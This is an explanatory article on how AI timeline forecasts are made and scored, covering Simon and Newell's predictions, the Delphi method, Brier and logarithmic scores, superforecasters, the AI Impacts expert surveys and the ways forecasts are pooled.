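# Forecasting AI milestones, and whether AI now forecasts better than people

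## What an AI timeline forecast is and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a particular benchmark score or the ability to do every human job. Most people quote only the median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such dates, so it matters how well people forecast them. A newer question is whether groups of people still forecast better than machines. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup of the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times.

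If people have a poor record of forecasting AI milestones, a machine could outperform them without being very accurate, and planners would have a reason to consult one. If machines forecast oil prices and epidemics better than people do, planners may also want to ask them about the future of AI, though skill at forecasting four months ahead may not carry over to events decades away. Comparing people with machines is only meaningful if both answer the same questions under the same scoring rules.

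### Early predictions

Predictions with deadlines are nearly as old as AI itself. On 14 November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on behalf of himself and fellow pioneer Allen Newell. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the following ten years. The first three were that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the predictions in full in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

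Simon and Newell had some evidence for their prediction. A program they had written with J. C. Shaw could prove mathematical theorems, another program played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". Ten years later, the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in 1997, so the prediction came true after forty years instead of ten.

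Simon then went much further, predicting that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the quotation to his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*, while *This week in The History of AI*, a web column, attributes it to his *The New Science of Management Decision*. By the mid-1980s, no machine could do all the work a person can.

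In the 1950s and 1960s, Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND, the American policy research institute, developed the Delphi method as a more systematic alternative to relying on one eminent person's confidence. The method collects expert opinion without letting the experts argue face to face, to stop a persuasive speaker, or a reluctance to back down in public, from deciding the result. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* describes participants sitting in separate cubicles, because the method depends on independent and anonymous answers.

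Gordon and Helmer (1964) applied the method to the next fifty years in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each went through four rounds, about two months apart. The science panel first listed possible breakthroughs, and the researchers condensed the list to 49. Each expert then spread probability for each item over a series of time intervals, and the researchers calculated the year by which that expert gave the item a 50% chance of having happened. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. In later rounds the experts saw how the group had answered, dissenters gave reasons, and everyone could revise their estimates. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975,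 with quartiles of 1972 and 1988.

This resembles a modern timeline, and it can be misread in the same way. The quartiles measure disagreement between experts, not any one expert's uncertainty. If every panel member gave 1975 as their 50% year, the quartiles would show no spread, even if each member allowed for decades of error.

The study also included an early AI milestone: a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 on them, where "understand" meant only that it could respond to questions printed in English. Gordon and Helmer's composite picture of the year 2000 included "high-IQ machines", but no such machine existed in 2000. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the many predictions that came true. A 50% year means the panel thought the event was as likely as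 not to happen by then. If a panel places its 50% years well, about half of the events should happen late, so neither a late event nor a list of successes shows how good the panel was.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Simon and Newell gave dates without probabilities, so we can't tell whether they thought a computer chess champion by 1967 was nearly certain or only more likely than not. Those two forecasts would get very different scores. A probability forecast attaches a number to the event. Someone who gives 80% is claiming that, of the many events they give 80%, about four in five will happen.

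A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event counts as having happened. Of the four predictions of 1957, only the one about chess comes close to having any. Judges could disagree about which theorems are important and whether most psychological theories take the form of programs. Even the chess prediction is ambiguous, since beating the champion in a match is not quite the same as holding the title. A question from the 2026 Metaculus Cup was more precise, with a numerical threshold and a rule about whom to count. As the Hindustan Times gives it, the question was whether the hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who were not passengers on the ship MV Hondius.

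The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. For a Delphi item on drugs to control personality, the panel's median date in the first round of estimates was 2050. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the experts were interpreting the question in different ways, so they reworded it, and the median fell to 2000. After another rewording, which specified widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol, it fell to 1983. Wording does not explain the whole shift, because the panel's membership changed between rounds and the experts had also seen one another's reasons. Still, a reader who saw only the first and last dates would think that the experts had changed their minds about pharmacology. Two headline dates for "human-level AI" may likewise differ partly because the questions were worded differently.

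Most good forecasts start from a base rate, the frequency with which events of the same kind have happened before. If it has rained on three days in ten at this time of year, 30% is a sensible forecast for tomorrow before considering other evidence. The hard part is deciding which events count as the same kind. A machine that does all human work has never existed, and some people doubt that probabilities mean anything for unique events. But Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that every event is unique in some respect, and that uniqueness depends on how one defines the comparison class. For the chess prediction, one could have used the record of ambitious ten-year promises about new technology or the recent rate of improvement of game-playing programs. These would have given different starting points, and no rule determines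 which to use.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good forecasts need more than calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

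### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The most common one comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that forecasters were choosing forecasts to improve their scores instead of reporting what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

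A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone with no opinion who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than that.

Because the error is squared, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero exactly when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Brier thought that a forecaster who tried to win by reporting only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.16, but if they round up to 100% to sound decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.20.

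The leftover term, p(1 − p), depends on the question, not the forecaster. A perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on questions whose true chance is 80%, but about 0.01 on questions whose true chance is 99%. A raw Brier score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the questions were, and comparing two forecasters who answered different sets can easily mislead.

Brier's own example sets a forecaster against the base rate. It rained on three of ten occasions. Repeating 30% each time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.095, so the forecaster could evidently tell one occasion from another. (Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Much of the literature on forecasting tournaments still uses that scale. An impressive 0.14 there is 0.07 on the scale used here.)

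The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and lower is better, but it gives a far larger penalty for confident mistakes.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
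| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The last three rows hardly differ under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, giving 0.1% to something that then happens brings about the same penalty as ten answers of 50% combined, and giving it 0% brings an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. Which score is better depends on the use. If a decision-maker will ignore anything below 1%, the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal, and it barely changes the Brier score. However, a single mistyped probability can ruin a forecaster's average logarithmic score.

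Both rules apply to timelines, because a timeline is in effect a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the milestone will arrive by the end of each year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. At the end of 2028, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the milestone has not arrived and 0.81 if it has, so scoring can start well before 2035. But the yearly forecasts all concern one event, so several years without the milestone provide much less evidence about the forecaster's accuracy than the same number of separate questions would.

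### Why one question settles almost nothing

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI system will reach some benchmark score by December, and another gives 80%. The system reaches it, so they score 0.16 and 0.04. Despite the large gap in scores, this is weak evidence that the second forecaster is better, because the event was only 1.33 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (0.8 divided by 0.6). An observer who had thought them equally credible should now put 57% on the second forecaster being the better guide, up from 50%. If the system had failed, which the second forecaster gave a 20% chance, the first would have scored better, 0.36 to 0.64.

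If the two forecasters give the same probabilities as before on each of fifty such questions, and forty of the events happen, the evidence favours the forecaster who gave 80% by about 97 to 1. A long run of questions can reveal skill, provided the questions are reasonably independent. Questions about AI often aren't, because one strong new model can settle a dozen of them in a week.

A single outcome is strong evidence against a forecaster only if they were nearly certain it wouldn't happen, for example if they gave it a 0.1% chance. If they called it impossible, the outcome proves them wrong.

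### The tournament that produced the superforecasters

Separating skill from luck takes hundreds of questions and many forecasters, and nobody had tried it on that scale for world politics until the US intelligence community funded it. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, professionals forecasting political events up to five years ahead had struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. A National Academy of Sciences report then urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. In response, the intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which five university teams competed.

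One of the teams was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Mellers and colleagues report that it collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, it won by a wide margin each year, and IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which studied 743 of the volunteers over the first two years, reports that entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, so the volunteers were not a cross-section of the public.

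At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them into elite teams for the next year. If their high scores had been luck, the group's scores should have fallen back towards the average on new questions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found no such decline two years in a row.

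About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. By luck alone, about 2% of them would have stayed in the top 2%. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. Teams of superforecasters had Brier scores 15% to 30% lower than those of prediction markets, in which traders bet on the outcomes, and the markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%.

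In perhaps the most quoted comparison, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The Hindustan Times gives 60 days instead of 100, but for a narrower measure of how reliably people could tell events that would happen from events that would not.

Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from working with other superforecasters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. The year-to-year figures therefore reflect both individual talent and the benefit of working in these teams. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. When trained forecasters recorded which principles from their training they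 had used, only looking for comparison classes (base rates) showed a significant positive correlation with success.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI timelines. The organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, and most resolved between a month and a year later. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years out, and he concludes that the tournament gives no direct evidence on how predictable advanced AI is. He still recommends the superforecasters' methods, because they look like general habits of accurate thinking and because people who were accurate on one kind of geopolitical question tended to be accurate on others. His recommendation is reasonable, but nobody has yet scored a few hundred twenty-year forecasts by the same people, and the 0.65 correlation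 comes from questions that resolved within months.

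## Asking AI researchers when machines will match people

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 forecasts came from 82 experts. AI Impacts now emails similar questions to about 20,000 AI researchers at a time. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the first wave led to the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

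In the latest wave of the survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. To get such a date, the organisers have to decide whom to ask, how to word the milestone, and whether to ask for a year or a probability. They then turn each person's few numbers into a full distribution and pool the distributions. Some of these choices barely affect the date, but the wording of the milestone shifts it by more than half a century.

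### Whom to ask

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some people at the time expected very capable machines within a few decades, while others treated the idea as science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what the best experts thought. The experts expected superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, to arrive less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

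The results of a survey like this depend on which groups the organisers pick and how many people in each group reply. For instance, researchers who attend conferences about human-level AI probably expect it sooner than researchers who work on speech recognition.

AI Impacts instead selects people by where they have published. It writes individually to every author from leading AI venues whose contact details it can find. It used two venues until 2022 and six in 2023: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Outsiders can check this rule, and nobody has to judge case by case who counts as an expert.

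The rule still makes some researchers more likely to be included than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results of the 2024 wave, says the organisers think their sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues. Researchers at these companies often see new systems before anyone else does.

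The table lists the four survey waves. HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is AI Impacts' term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates come from Portfolio, the response rates for the first three waves from the FAQ, and the respondent counts from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
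|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first wave, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the third. The 2024 paper puts the drop since 2022 at 13 years, which implies 2060 for the 2022 wave instead of Portfolio's 2059. For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 wave was much larger.

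The date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved about 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after the survey. Researchers placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

AI Impacts keeps the questions nearly identical so that it can compare waves. If the wording biases every wave's answers in the same direction, the trend should still be informative even when the dates aren't. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is less reliable because AI Impacts widened the sample between them. Some of the drop could come from asking different people, though on the risk of human extinction the wider sample gave similar answers to the earlier samples.

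AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 wave only in September 2026, so the newest answers are nearly two years old. The respondents had not seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. The forecast date once moved by 13 years in fourteen months, so 2042 may be a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer today.

### How to word the milestone

AI Impacts asks about human-level performance in two ways. One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The other is about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them, and exclude cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted onto a jury.

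Respondents put full automation decades later than HLMI, although the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. In the 2022 wave, the 50% date for full automation was 2164, about a century after the date for HLMI. In the 2023 wave, the dates were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI, a gap of 69 years. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave they were 2098 and 2042, a gap of 56 years.

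AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. The gap more likely comes from how respondents interpret the questions. Before the HLMI question, they are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some ways progress could stall. Before the question on full automation, they estimate dates for several specific occupations. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. The organisers of the 2024 wave suggest that differences in definitions and question format contribute to the gap, but say it is unclear why it is so large.

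The survey doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. "Every task" may be so abstract that people answer too quickly and give too early a date, or people who picture whole professions may consider laws and customs despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Quoting only one of the dates leaves out a very different account of what researchers believe.

In practice, the earlier date, HLMI, seems to get most of the attention, though the evidence comes from a small sample. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 wave for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for at least one of the milestones, six gave only HLMI and one gave both HLMI and full automation.

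### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the format of the question. It asks half of the respondents in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For full automation, the longest period is 50 years instead of 40. The table shows the median answers in 2023, as Adamczewski gives them.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
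|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, the median respondent said 20, which is about 2043. Respondents who were instead asked for the probability by a given year gave a median of only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or about 2063. The format alone moved the date by about 20 years, although a person with a settled view would give matching answers in both formats.

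Across the survey's milestones, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities systematically made later forecasts than those who were given probabilities and asked for years. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the first group gave automation a 50% chance by 2043. In the second group, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers for when the chance would reach 50%.

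One plausible reason is that asking for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving assumes that it will arrive eventually. A respondent who doubts this has to enter an enormous number, whereas in the other format they can answer 0%. Some respondents did enter enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

AI Impacts found in its early surveys that answers depend on how the question is framed. It has kept all the versions in every survey since and mentions the effect when it reports results. This is better than using a single version, since surveys that do so probably have the same problem without showing it. But the published 2047 date blends the two formats, which cancels their errors only if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late.

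### From three numbers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. The organisers need a complete curve showing the probability of arrival by each year, partly because they cannot otherwise combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities. The curve also lets them compare survey waves, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each wave.

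Through the 2023 wave, analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in the probabilities. As in the Brier score, squared error gives little weight to large proportional errors in small probabilities. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is small, but the curve cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in five thousand.

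Adamczewski estimates that this method fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. When the curve can't match all three points, it tends to match two and miss the third, which is always an outer point rather than the 50% one. He tried a logarithmic measure of error, which penalises such misses much more heavily, and more flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points.

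Neither change affected the pooled result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the bad ones had little effect on it. The choice of curve matters for estimating what a particular researcher believes about the distant future, but it can't explain why the survey's headline dates are so far apart.

### Pooling the curves

The organisers then combine the respondents' curves into one. Up to the 2023 wave, they did this by averaging the probabilities from all the curves for each year. The 2047 date is the year this average reaches 50%. It is the median of the pooled distribution, which is not the same as the date the median researcher would give.

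Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few answers in the hundreds of thousands of years would dominate the average. Some statisticians recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives about 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result regardless of the others.

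Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean because it gives the same result whether one takes it over probabilities or over years. The mean and median can differ a lot when opinion is split. For example, if five researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2060 at 2%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 95%, the mean is 39% and the median is 5%. If the middle researcher switches from 5% to 85%, the mean rises to 55% and the median to 85%. Opinion on full automation is split in roughly this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

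He also merged the HLMI and full-automation answers into one estimate, giving them equal weight. The table shows how much these choices change the results of a single survey.

| Answers from the 2023 wave | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
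| Both together, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published date for full automation is 2116, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's comparison.)

The merged curve reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI curve, even though the much later answers on full automation make up half its weight. This happens because the merged curve uses the median, which starts out below the mean and later rises above it, making the pooled forecast look more confident. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

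He is moderately confident about merging the two milestones. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them pick the one that suits them. He adds that the organisers already merge the two question formats, which also produce conflicting answers. These are reasonable points about communication, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that can't both be right, and nothing in the survey suggests that the right answer is between them.

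### The spread behind the median

The pooled date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. Of his proposals, Adamczewski is most confident in the one to show this spread. When he merged the two milestones, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

Readers of the earlier papers could easily miss how much respondents disagreed. The charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band around the average. The band showed how much the average might have changed if AI Impacts had drawn a different sample of the same size. With thousands of respondents, an average can be very precise even when they disagree widely. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

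Some of the spread arises because people who answered different versions of the question gave different dates. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided. The result is similar for a planner, because in both cases a single date suggests much more agreement than exists.

AI Impacts accepts the criticism of individual experts, since forecasts this varied mean that they must be fairly inaccurate on average. It adds that this doesn't tell us whether their combined judgment is good. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but only if the errors are largely independent. AI researchers' errors may not be, because they read the same papers and see the same product launches.

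### The people who do not answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. If their views differ from the participants' views, a larger sample won't correct the resulting bias, because it only reduces random error.

The median answer in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. As a rough calculation, suppose that researchers with earlier dates than that were twice as likely to reply as researchers with later ones. Correcting for this would move the median to about the 63rd percentile of the original answers, which is somewhere between 20 years and the 85th percentile answer of 50 years. A bias this strong could therefore shift the date by years or even decades, though probably by less than the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation.

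AI Impacts replies that its response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003) found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) got 4% in a similar survey of AI researchers. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but even with a normal response rate, the people who replied may not be typical.

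AI Impacts' other replies are stronger. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered payment and sent many reminders to give people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to answer. 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few of them can have quit because they disliked what they read.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier than others. On that evidence, a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

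Most of the public argument about non-response has been about a different survey question, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question. This led to alarming headlines and a critical article, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024 the median was 10%, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Critics suspect that worried researchers are more willing to take part. AI Impacts answers that in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject.

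This is a good reply about risk, but it doesn't resolve the question about dates. Even a vague invitation to a survey on the future of AI progress might appeal to researchers who are excited about rapid progress and not at all worried.

### Experts in AI who are not experts in forecasting

AI researchers know how current systems work, but turning that knowledge into a probability for 2045 takes a different skill. Superforecasters earned their title by making forecasts that organisers later scored. AI Impacts chooses its respondents for their publications, and they spend about 15 minutes on the questionnaire. Some panels include superforecasters to try to add forecasting skill.

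People without practice may also handle probabilities badly. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If the way a question is asked can change answers this much, a researcher's "5%" might mean little more than "unlikely".

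AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 10%, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. And AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, so it may not replicate. These arguments work well for very small probabilities but less well for the dates, because researchers' answers shifted by 20 years between the survey's two formats for no good reason.

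AI Impacts largely agrees with the broader criticism that nobody has a sound basis for forecasting such things, and it doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. But it argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or to rush it depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. It adds that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and following them up with more dedicated analysis, instead of acting on the exact figures.

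That defence supports a modest use of the survey. The answers show that many researchers take seriously the possibility of HLMI within a few decades, which is useful to know if a policy assumes that none do. A planner choosing between 2042 and 2098 needs other evidence, such as a record of how such forecasts have turned out.

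## Pooling forecasts on platforms, in markets and in expert panels

Most of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have no record as forecasters, and each survey records their views at a single point in time. Other organisations collect forecasts from people who forecast regularly and revise their answers as news arrives. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, prediction markets derive a price from bets, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In 2026, Metaculus and the panel gave median dates for some form of general AI that ranged from 2028 to 2050. Meanwhile, a small group that builds explicit models of AI progress came to expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

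### Why a pooled forecast beats its average member

The case for pooling rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose several people each give a probability f for an event, m is the mean of their forecasts, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Each person's error splits into two parts:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)². Now average over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The average of (f − m)² is the variance of the forecasts, so after rearranging:

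squared error of the mean = mean squared error − variance of the forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, the squared error is the Brier score. The pooled forecast's score is therefore better than the average score of the individual forecasts by exactly the variance of those forecasts, and the two scores are equal only if all the forecasts are the same.

For example, suppose three people give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The variance of their forecasts is 0.027. The mean forecast is 0.7, and its squared error of 0.09 equals the average squared error minus the variance (0.117 − 0.027).

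The pool beat the average member here, but the person who said 0.9 beat the pool. On any single question, at least one member does as well as the mean forecast or better. Pools rank near the top over many questions because different people do best on different ones. If two events both happen, and one person gave them 0.9 and 0.5 while another gave them 0.5 and 0.9, each person's average score is 0.13. The mean forecast is 0.7 for both events and scores 0.09, which is better than either person's average.

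The identity doesn't guarantee that a pool beats most of its members. If four people give a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens and a fifth gives 0.1, the mean forecast is 0.74. It scores 0.068, which is worse than the 0.01 that each of the four scores.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose the three forecasters had all missed the same news and given 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 instead. They would disagree as much as before, so the variance would still be 0.027, but their mean squared error would rise to 0.387 and the pool's error from 0.09 to 0.36. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which people differ, so the error they share remains.

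The same holds for dates. If each forecaster's error in years is a shared part b plus an individual part with variance s², and the individual parts are independent, then the expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts is b² + s²/n. With a shared error of 10 years and individual errors of typically 20 years, one forecaster will typically be off by about 22 years. Averaging 100 forecasters reduces this to 10.2 years, and averaging 10,000 reduces it only to 10.0.

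People who forecast AI rely on much of the same evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in response. But *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so hardly any outsiders could check the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, it has pushed many forecasts in the same direction, and pooling them won't correct the error.

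### Ways to pool

The mean is only one way to combine forecasts. The table applies four rules to the same five forecasts (5%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%) and gives each rule's Brier score for each outcome.

| Rule | Pooled forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean, with double weight for the two highest forecasters | 66% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
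| Mean, pushed away from 50% | 69% | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the lone 5% is. That helps if the person mistyped, but it discards useful information if they knew something the others didn't. Metaculus uses a median and gives recent forecasts more weight, so that users who stopped paying attention years ago have less influence on the figure.

Weighting forecasters by their record makes sense if the two forecasters who gave the highest numbers in the example have been the most accurate. Organisers have enough resolved questions to check this for elections and oil prices, but not for AI twenty years ahead, so any weights would have to come from questions that resolve sooner.

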